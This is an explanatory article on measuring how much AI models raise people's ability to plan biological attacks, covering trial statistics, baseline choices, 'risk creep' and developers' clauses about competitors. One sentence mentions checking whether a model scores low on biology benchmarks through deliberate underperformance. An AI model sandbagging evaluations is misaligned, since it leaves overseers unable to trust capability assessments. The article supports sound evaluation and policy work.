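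The dispute was mainly about how OpenAI had tested for statistical significance. It compared the groups separately on each measure and each task, then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. The correction guards against false positives, because 20 tests on pure noise will on average produce one "significant" result at the usual cut-off. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all 50 would lower the cut-off to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

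Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have tested only whether the model made people more accurate. In his view, the Bonferroni correction suits a search through many unrelated comparisons without a prior hypothesis, but OpenAI had one obvious question. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that strict corrections can hide real risks, and want researchers to report p-values with and without correction.

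Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He counted the experts who scored at least 8 out of 10, a level OpenAI had used as a sign of concern, and found more of them with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks. He compared this with five coin tosses all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain better biologists, it would have tended to score higher on every task. He also pointed to one task on which 4 of 25 experts reached that level with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. That is a fourfold difference, but if GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

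Marcus makes a stronger point when he argues that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. With 25 people per group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, and the correction makes detection harder. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, adds that the same score differences could have been significant with more participants. He also criticises OpenAI's scoring rule, under which someone who missed an early step earned nothing for later steps, even correct ones. OpenAI's reason was that a real attempt would fail at the missed step. But a nearly complete answer that misses an early step then scores about the same as an empty one, so the rule can hide partial help from the model.

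Researchers need a different kind of test to claim that uplift is small. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect can be and still count as harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. OpenAI had set no such limit. It acknowledged that it did not know what size of increase would be dangerous, and that overlooking a real risk could be far more harmful than a false alarm. Its test therefore could not support the words "at most". The trial gives some evidence that GPT-4 improved experts' written answers, but does not establish by how much. Marcus proposed a larger trial of experts with a single test chosen in advance, which would have been more informative.

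Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out a plan. According to Walsh, the press release for RAND's report stated that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, a claim he considers too strong for a planning exercise. OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to get online than its researchers had expected, and suggested that a lack of laboratory access and specialist skill was more likely to hold attackers back. A strong internet baseline may be one reason GPT-4 added so little.

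### Anthropic's trials

Trials of this kind remained rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of seven AI developers, lists only Anthropic as having run one, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study 18 months earlier.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor. The control group had only "basic internet resources", which may or may not have included AI answers in search results. The other participants also had Claude without its safeguards and with its extended reasoning and research tools. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans.

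The control group averaged 25%, compared with 63% for participants with Claude Opus 4 and 42% for those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. Anthropic calculated uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one error serious enough to count as a critical failure.

Anthropic compared these ratios with two limits from its analysis of the threat. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. But the control group scored 25%, so the ratio could not exceed 4, even if everyone with the model wrote a perfect plan. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, it could not exceed 0.75, so no model could have reached the upper limit by either measure. If the control group had scored 15%, a score of 75% with the model would have given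 a ratio of 5.

The ratio for Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Caution was reasonable with groups this small. The card reports a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points on the average scores for the control group and for Opus 4, but doesn't define it. If both averages could be off by the full margin, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Even if the margin only describes how much individual participants varied, a 95% interval for the ratio would run from below 2 to above 3.5, which includes the 2.8 limit.

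Scoring can also change a ratio. The same card gives Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, a ratio of 1.53 under what Anthropic calls Deloitte's updated rubric, while Vaccaro and colleagues list 2.1 for the trial reported in that model's own system card. The rubric change is the most likely reason for the drop, which is about two-thirds the size of the gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

| Trial | Tools without the model | Participants | Time allowed | Difference with the model | Uncertainty |
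|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, two models from 2023 | Internet, without the dark web | 12 teams of three | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | −0.22 on a 9-point scale | p = 0.64 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 with experts | Internet, AI forbidden | 50 | Five hours | +0.88 on a 10-point scale | Not significant after correction |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 with students | Internet, AI forbidden | 50 | Five hours | +0.25 on a 10-point scale | Not significant after correction |
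| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Basic internet resources | Groups of 8–10 | Up to two days | +17 percentage points | Scores ±11 to 13 points |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Basic internet resources | Groups of 8–10 | Up to two days | +38 percentage points | Scores ±13 points |

Anthropic continued to run uplift trials in 2026. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes one in creative biology, which concerns unusual problems in biological engineering. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which the control group scored 0.27 on average and the best condition, labelled "agentic Mythos Preview", scored 0.68. That is about 2.5 times the control score, but the ratio measures uplift only if people took part in that condition. If the model worked alone, the ratio measures the model's own ability. Participants with Mythos Preview made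 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6.

The control score of 0.27 is close to the 25% in the 2025 trial, but the tasks were different, so the similarity doesn't show that people with only the internet performed the same as the year before.

### AI inside the control group

When OpenAI ran its study, participants could avoid AI by not using a few named products. By 2026, an ordinary search could return an unrequested AI answer above the links. If the model behind that answer is nearly as good as the one under test, the trial compares two AI models.

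AI-written web pages are harder to exclude because neither the participant nor the researcher can reliably tell whether a model wrote a given tutorial or forum answer. Anyone can also read such a page, even if safeguards would now make the model that wrote it refuse the question.

Participants may also use AI deliberately. About half of OpenAI's student participants already used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. Daily users have to break a habit to work without AI, and the temptation to use it is considerable when they work at home for several days. Control participants who think the other group has an unfair advantage may cheat to catch up, or may stop trying. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns of spillover, where people with the model pass on what they learn to colleagues without it. When participants work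 together, it recommends randomizing by group, for example by giving a whole team the same tools.

Covert use usually makes a model look less helpful than it is. If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses an equally good model, and those people are otherwise typical, then:

measured difference = (1 − *c*) × true difference

Researchers who know *c*, the share of the control group that uses AI against the rules, can recover the true difference by dividing the measured one by 1 − *c*. In practice, they can only estimate *c* from logs or confessions, and the people who break the rules are probably better than average at using AI. Cheating also shrinks the measured difference, which makes it harder to detect. If a quarter of the control group cheats, a trial needs about 1.8 times as many participants to have the same chance of finding the effect.

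AI-free comparisons are also disappearing outside trials of biological planning. To judge how much Claude Opus 4.5 sped up Anthropic's research, the company asked 18 technical staff, mostly chosen from the heaviest users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to estimate their productivity gain. The median estimate was 100%, or a doubling, and the mean was 220%, which suggests that a few people gave very high figures. No control group worked without AI, so the baseline was each person's estimate of how fast they would have worked without it.

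National and global statistics have the same problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much harm AI adds to cybercrime. Its baseline for harm without AI is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, taken from an early 2026 estimate of total cybercrime damage. Because that estimate is of damage that actually occurred, the baseline includes any harm from criminals' use of AI in the years it covers.

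### Blocking, monitoring and frozen tools

The simplest remedy is to block chatbots and AI search features. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions restricting the sites that participants can visit. A list of forbidden sites becomes outdated as new services appear, and participants can still read AI-written pages on permitted sites. A list of allowed sites, such as journals and scientific databases, is easier to enforce but removes much of what a real searcher would use. That can lower the control group's score and exaggerate uplift, whereas contamination leads to underestimating it.

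Monitoring helps but gets harder as trials get longer. OpenAI could watch its experts' screens because the sessions lasted at most five hours. RAND ran its seven-week exercise inside a protected network, but it could hardly have supervised 80 hours of work per person in the same way. Realistic trials need to be long because a determined attacker can work for months. Designers must therefore choose between a short trial with a clean control group and a longer one in which they trust participants to follow the rules.

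A more ambitious remedy is to freeze the control group's tools at an earlier date, such as 2021 or 2023, using a stored copy of the web, an offline library of papers or a date filter on a search engine. Date filters are the weakest option because publishers edit old pages and a current search engine still ranks the results. A stored copy would lack much paywalled material, and interactive services such as specialist databases and advice forums would no longer work. People using such a copy would probably do worse than real searchers did at the time. This is a particular problem for OpenAI's High biology threshold, which assumes *unlimited* access to the tools of 2021.

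The two dates also describe different baselines, because the tools of 2021 predate ChatGPT. By the end of 2023 the public had ChatGPT and GPT-4, and OpenAI had to forbid AI features in search in the instructions for its trial, published the next month. A trial with tools frozen at 2023 would be easier to build because the material is more recent, but its designers would have to specify a month and decide whether to allow chatbots.

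No method can hold participants' own knowledge and skills at the level of an earlier year. A student in 2026 may know more biology than a student in 2021 because they learnt it with a chatbot as a tutor, but they may also be worse at searching the literature unaided. Either change would move the baseline, and a trial that recruits people today can't separate these changes from the effect of the tools.

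Researchers could instead reuse the results of old control groups, such as the internet-only participants in OpenAI's trial, who worked before AI answers were common. A new group would do the same tasks with a newer model, and researchers would compare the two groups' scores. This avoids rebuilding an earlier internet, but it gives up random assignment, so differences in recruitment or motivation could affect the result. The change in Sonnet 3.7's ratio shows why stored scores alone would not be enough. Developers would need to keep the old participants' written answers so that the same graders could mark old and new work together, without knowing which was which.

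### Is an early date still the right comparison?

The main argument for a fixed early date is that it lets evaluators measure the total change. In the earlier example, novices succeed 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 28% with today's search engines and 30% with a new model. A trial with a current internet-only group would miss the 18-point rise between the first two figures, even if AI answers in search account for all of it. Small gains from one release to the next could be missed in the same way.

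A fixed date also keeps other companies' decisions from changing the baseline. If a search company set its AI to refuse more biology questions, today's internet would become less useful to an attacker, and the measured uplift of every other model could suddenly rise. Uplift measured against the tools of 2021 would stay the same.

The argument against an early baseline is that nobody planning an attack in 2026 is limited to the tools of 2021. In the example, safeguards on the new model could prevent at most the last 2 points of success, because anyone it refused could go back to a search engine. An early baseline also stops distinguishing between models once one gives enough help to pass the threshold, because nearly every capable model after it will pass too, whether it adds a lot to what is already available or nothing. The comparison also becomes harder to test each year as the old tools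 disappear and fewer people are used to them.

Some thresholds don't specify a date but present the same difficulty. Anterola and colleagues classify the cyberattack threshold in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework as specifying its comparison, "without generative AI". That wording excludes AI answers more clearly than "internet access" does and lets the baseline include new papers and ordinary software. But a world with today's research and no generative AI has never existed, so evaluators would have to imagine it or use older tools instead.

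The internet as it was at an early date is the better baseline for deciding when safeguards are needed. A danger remains after it has spread through search engines, and a developer that measures only against the current internet could stop protecting its models because others had failed to protect theirs. The current internet is the better baseline for predicting what one release will change. A trial could measure both with three groups, one using archived tools, one using today's internet, and one using today's internet and the model. It would need 50% more participants than a two-group trial of the same precision, and the archived tools would still have the flaws of a rebuilt internet.

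By mid-2026 Anthropic was giving prominence to another comparison, between new models and existing ones. The summary in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 judged the model against the company's most capable existing one, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the new model with Claude Fable 5.

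## Earlier models and competitors' models as the baseline

A developer can compare a new model with its own previous model, a competitor's model, or everything already available to the public, including open-weight models. Suppose novices complete a task 10% of the time without AI, 24% with the developer's previous model, 27% with a competitor's model and 29% with the best public tools combined. If they succeed 30% of the time with the new model, its uplift is 20 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline, 6 over the previous model, 3 over the competitor's model and 1 over everything public.

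The comparisons also require different knowledge. A developer has full access to its previous model and that model's test results. It can usually test a competitor's closed model only as a customer, with the competitor's safeguards on. To compare its model with everything publicly available, it has to decide which of many models and tools an attacker would find and be able to use.

### Relative capability assessments

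Comparing a new model with a previous one takes the fewest resources because it needs no human participants. A developer runs the same benchmarks on the new model and on one it has already evaluated, then infers the difference in risk from the difference in scores. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment.

The Forum describes two results that let a developer conclude the new model is acceptable. In the first, the new model is less capable than one the developer considers safe without safeguards. In the second, it is about as capable as a model that is safe only because of its safeguards, so the developer must apply similar safeguards to the new one.

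For biology, developers commonly use LAB-Bench, which tests practical research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge that malicious actors may want. They add general tests of science and reasoning because scores on these tend to rise with ability in specialised fields. Developers have to prompt the new model and the baseline model in the same style, check that neither was trained on the test questions, and find out whether a low score reflects inability, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance.

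If the new model beats every earlier reference, the need for deeper testing depends on how close it may be to a threshold and how well the benchmarks predict real-world ability. The Forum accepts a modest gain without in-depth tests when the model is clearly far from the threshold. When the model is closer, a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to a large one in practice. Many developers also decide in advance that a certain size of gain or length of time will trigger fuller tests, however far the model seems from the threshold. A new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model's general scores are lower than its predecessor's.

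The method relies on the earlier assessment being correct. If a developer wrongly cleared the reference model, it will also wrongly clear every later model with the same scores. A correct assessment can also become outdated, because people often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities soon after its release. The Forum suggests that developers could treat assessment results as valid for a limited time. The method is also less reliable when the reference model comes from another company, since developers run and score the same benchmarks differently.

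### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, gives such comparisons a formal role. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that sign to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Measure 10.2 waives the model report summary if the model is "similarly safe or safer", and the framework summary if all the company's models meet that standard.

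Signatories must also have independent evaluators test their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, describes an exemption for a company that can demonstrate that its model is similarly safe to another that already complies with the Code. The company must show that the two models have comparable benchmark scores and are similar in other ways, such as architecture. Because developers typically have this information only about their own models, they will mostly use the exemption within one product line. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on that demonstration for Sonnet.

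The Code's glossary defines similar models by their propensities (how they tend to behave) and affordances (what their tools and access allow them to do), as well as their capabilities. Comparisons apply to individual model versions, so a version with weaker safeguards counts separately from the version that passed.

Strictly requiring each new model to be at least as safe as its reference model would prevent risk from rising. In practice, evaluators cannot establish exact equality, so they have to tolerate small differences. If they tolerated a 5% increase in risk each time, and each exempted model could serve as the reference for the next, risk could rise by 63% over ten models.

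### How small increases add up

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, apply this concern to all comparisons with recent models. Major developers use marginal risk to decide whether to develop and release models, but Alaga and Chen found that the developers' policies do not consistently specify whether the baseline is pre-AI or post-AI. The paper defines a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

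A post-AI baseline moves because each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. A developer that accepts every release whose uplift falls below some threshold will never count the gains from earlier releases again. The danger is that each release can look safe while the total uplift reaches a level the developer would have rejected from a single release.

Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time without AI, and that each of six successive models multiplies their success rate by 1.2. Developers add safeguards only if a model raises success by a factor of 1.5 or more.

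| Release | Success rate | Ratio to the previous release | Ratio to the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 12.0% | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 14.4% | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 17.3% | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 20.7% | 1.2 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 24.9% | 1.2 | 2.49 |
| 6 | 29.9% | 1.2 | 2.99 |

No release reaches the bar of 1.5 when developers compare it with the one before, yet together the six almost triple the success rate. Against the pre-AI baseline, the third release would already have passed the bar. If six companies had released one model each, each could truthfully report that it had raised success by only a fifth over the previous model. Stating the bar as a difference would not necessarily help, because the individual gains range from 2 to 5 percentage points and none would reach a 6-point bar.

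Small steps are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% at the usual significance level, but only about 60 in each group for a rise from 10% to 30%. Trials as small as those developers have published would probably find no significant uplift at any of the six steps.

The example assumes that attackers can get help from each model and that this help adds to what they already had. Effective safeguards would prevent a release from raising the baseline, and a model would add little if it helped only with a step that earlier models had already made easy. The example therefore shows that total risk can grow unnoticed under a post-AI baseline, but not that it has grown or by how much.

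Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds use existing tools as the baseline without giving a date, so the baseline can shift as new tools appear. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem because its baseline is fixed at 2021. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic also used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards, although its threshold doesn't state a date.

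The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It warns of this danger, which it calls "risk creep", but also sees drawbacks in a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and companies may be unable to maintain it without shared standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for instance, someone comparing today with 2021 could attribute some of the resulting change to AI.

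Google compares each new version with the last one it assessed in full, which combines the two approaches. In the example, a bar of 1.5 would then trigger a full assessment at the third release. Risk could still rise gradually if that assessment covered only what the model adds to those already available, so it has to cover the total risk.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest to follow because no company controls aggregate risk.

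### Clauses about competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the research non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted 13 organisations with published frameworks as of October 2025. It found that at least six of them refer explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. These six are the companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

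Microsoft and Amazon consider existing tools, which can include competitors' models, when they decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic instead allowed for changes to the safeguards they require once a model reaches a threshold. A company can therefore use an early baseline to decide that a model is dangerous and a current one to decide how strictly to protect it.

OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports that claim.

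Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, envisaged looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Under the policy from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It might do so because its own contribution to the risk would be small, and it would also press the US government to regulate. If companies include competitors' expected models in the baseline, Koessler and colleagues point out, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

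In February 2025, Google's framework allowed weaker security if a model's capabilities resembled those of widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. This used the other models' safety record as evidence that the capability was tolerable. By September, it was enough that the other models were public and had weaker security, a condition that relies on the idea that strong security achieves little when a similar model is easier to steal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised the September version for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify releases, and lowered Google's score for how it defines acceptable risk.

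Under Meta's 2025 definition, a model is critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, the scenario could occur with only one of them, so neither model would meet the definition.

Three of these companies' policies still included comparisons with competitors in 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework remains in force, including its clause on competitors. Google's version 3.1 still lets the company consider competitors' models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

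### Do safeguards still help when a competitor has none?

The companies' reasoning is sound in its simplest form. Suppose 100 people attempt some harmful act, which succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 30% of the time with either of two equally capable models. One model has perfect safeguards and the other has none. If everyone the first model refuses switches to the second, 30 people succeed, as many as if neither model had safeguards. The first model's developer has then spent time and money, and perhaps lost customers, without preventing any harm.

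The argument is strongest for security against theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent one is free to download. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU Code appears to permit this comparison with open models for security measures, but they find it less clear whether the Code permits it for safeguards against misuse.

For misuse, the conclusion depends on how many people switch. If 80 of the 100 switch and 20 carry on without AI, 26 succeed, so the first company's safeguards prevent four successes, which is a large benefit given the scale of harm that frameworks address. Williams and colleagues doubt that everyone would switch, because attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous or may find it hard to use.

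A company that relaxes its safeguards must also be right about three things: that the other model has passed the threshold, that that model's safeguards are weaker, and that the change will not meaningfully increase total risk. If it had an 80% chance of being right about each, and the errors were independent, it would have a 51% chance of being right about all three.

Developers struggle to judge the capabilities of even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a competitor's model, a developer may have to rely on published results that come from different tests or exaggerate performance. Safeguards are also hard to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and a model's answers do not reveal them all. Competitive pressure may also lead a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate those of its competitors.

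The third judgement can fail even when the two models are equally capable overall, because attackers can use them together. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas and another at working out the details. Each might fail a test of the whole task, but a person using both could overcome the obstacles that stopped either model alone.

The marginal risk of accidents, unlike that of misuse, can remain high even when others are equally careless. *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post that rejects the concept of marginal risk, describes a hypothetical biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. If ten other laboratories are equally careless and their accidents are independent, the chance that none of the ten causes a pandemic in a given month is about 90%, so the eleventh still adds about 0.9 percentage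 points to the total risk. The post's objection therefore applies better to companies that excuse themselves by pointing to others than to marginal risk itself, which is still high here when correctly calculated. Likewise, if one chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second that is equally unreliable exposes more people to such advice.

Even correct judgements can lower standards across the industry. If companies match the weakest safeguards among their competitors, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor slows this decline but does not stop it, because OpenAI could relax its safeguards again if the competitor relaxed its own.

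Williams and colleagues also doubt that courts would always accept the argument that a harm would have happened anyway. They imagine a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause it. Each company could correctly argue that its own precautions alone would not have saved the worker, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable. Courts could reason the same way about several AI developers whose models contributed to one harm.

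### Open-weight models as a baseline

Open-weight models are the most stable part of a post-AI baseline. A competitor can strengthen the safeguards on a closed model or withdraw it, which would make any comparison with it out of date, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes opening a model as a one-way decision, because the company cannot close it again. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

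Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but running and modifying them takes substantial computing power and technical skill, so Tse and colleagues expect most of the risk from them to come from well-resourced attackers. A developer that assumes novices can already use the best open-weight model would therefore overestimate what novices can do without the developer's own model, and underestimate the uplift it provides. The barrier to using open-weight models can fall over time, since someone who removes a model's safeguards can share the modified version.

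A small marginal risk is a weaker reason for publishing a model's weights than for offering the model through a company's own service, because publication is permanent. If the risk estimate proves wrong, the company can restrict its service, but a developer of open weights can neither withdraw the model nor see how people use it. Suppose a model adds 1 percentage point to novices' success rate when its weights are published, and a new technique increases that uplift to 10 points a year later. The original estimate may have been accurate, but the developer cannot act on the new one. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set their capability triggers more conservatively.

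Open and closed developers can also justify each other's decisions. An open-weight developer might argue that closed models already have the same capability, and release its own model. Closed developers could then point to a freely available equivalent without lasting safeguards, and relax theirs. Both would be right that the capabilities are equal, but nobody would be restricting access any longer. The first comparison is mistaken because it ignores the closed models' safeguards. The public can use those models only with the safeguards in place, so the open-weight model adds everything the safeguards withheld.

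The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for comparison. This information would help a company judge whether a competitor's safeguards are weaker. But if the ecosystem baseline includes an equally capable open-weight model whose safeguards skilled users can remove, the commitment could require very little.

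## Novices as the people whose gain is measured

Most developers' thresholds for biological weapons concern people who are not specialists, so researchers who run uplift trials usually recruit novices, meaning people without specialist training in the task. This definition covers both a film graduate who has never studied biology and a biology student who has passed the exams but has hardly ever worked in a laboratory. A model can help one of them much more than the other.

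### Who counts as a novice

The largest laboratory trial of novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), defined them by practical experience. It accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on work in the relevant techniques, whatever they had studied. Half of the participants came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and technical subjects, and the rest from the humanities or elsewhere.

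*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of novice for tasks done at a computer. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific fields such as English, film and sociology, answered written questions. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds, who could all program, did coding and long problem-solving tasks. The pilot study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* used employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Some employees there may have advanced degrees in other sciences.

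Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights set both a minimum and a maximum level of training for biology novices in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). These novices must have passed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics. They may be studying for a life sciences degree but must not have finished one. For nuclear weapons, there is no minimum, and the maximum is two courses in nuclear science.

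| Study | Rule for taking part | Participants | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 trial | At least one university biology course | 50 students | Written |
| Hong and colleagues | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | 153, half from biological fields | Laboratory |
| Zhang and colleagues, written questions | Little or no experience of complex biology experiments | 10, mostly non-scientists | Written |
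| Zhang and colleagues, coding and long tasks | The same, plus programming skills | 47 with technical backgrounds | Computer-based |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | No laboratory experience | 10 employees of a national laboratory | Laboratory |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology | At least one relevant course, no finished degree | 139 | Written |

Gupta and colleagues exclude people with no training because they believe these people could not act on a model's instructions. But an uplift trial could test whether a model can make up for missing basics. They also exclude people with more training, partly on the grounds that existing skill would inflate the measured effect. In a trial with random assignment, the groups with and without the model both have that skill, so it largely cancels out. If trained people already succeed without the model, including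 them would lower the average gain.

The choice of novice can change the result even when the model and task stay the same. Suppose people with no scientific education never complete a task, with or without a model. Suppose also that science graduates from another field succeed 10% of the time without the model and 30% with it, and that trained laboratory workers succeed 90% and 95% of the time. The uplift for the three groups is 0, 20 and 5 percentage points. A trial that recruited equal numbers of non-scientists and science graduates would report an average uplift of 10 points, which is wrong for both groups.

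Hong and colleagues checked for such differences on one of their tasks and found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed the models' effect (p = 0.27). However, 84% of participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so there was little variation to compare.

### Floor and ceiling effects

In the example, the non-scientists show a floor effect, which occurs when a task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds with or without the model. The laboratory workers show a ceiling effect, which occurs when almost everyone succeeds either way. Both effects shrink the difference a trial can measure, so a result near zero does not mean the model gives no help.

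When a task is so hard that almost nobody finishes it, a model might still take people from the second of ten steps to the eighth. Researchers who record only whether people finish will miss that gain, because they will count failures in both groups. Such a floor effect can still help them estimate absolute risk. If none of 77 people with a model succeeded, the true success rate for similar people would probably be below about 4%. That would be reassuring if few people were likely to try, but less so if hundreds were.

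A control group that scores near the ceiling leaves too little room for improvement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a task as having high "resolution" if very few people in the control group can complete it. Making a task harder helps only up to a point, because if nobody can complete it even with the model, the trial is at the floor.

One remedy is to record progress on each step separately. The Los Alamos researchers recommend segments that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one, so that everyone provides data on every segment. The drawback is that a person who completes each segment from a fresh start may be unable to complete the whole procedure, because an early mistake can ruin everything after it.

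Pilot trials can also help researchers choose a task of suitable difficulty, but they can be misleading. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of their control group to complete the main sequence of tasks, but only 6.6% did.

### The eight-week laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and allowed unlimited attempts.

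All participants received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

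The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this its most demanding measure in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, and the test for a benefit gave p = 0.759. One more success in the group with models would have made the rates almost equal.

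So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the gain.

Results on individual tasks were more favourable to the models. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, which 68.8% completed with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). People with models also reached that goal about six days sooner. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who stopped coming,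 whose reasons may have differed between the groups.

### How the two estimates fit together

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that they had not planned before the trial. They fitted a statistical model to the successes and failures on all five tasks. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability, and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

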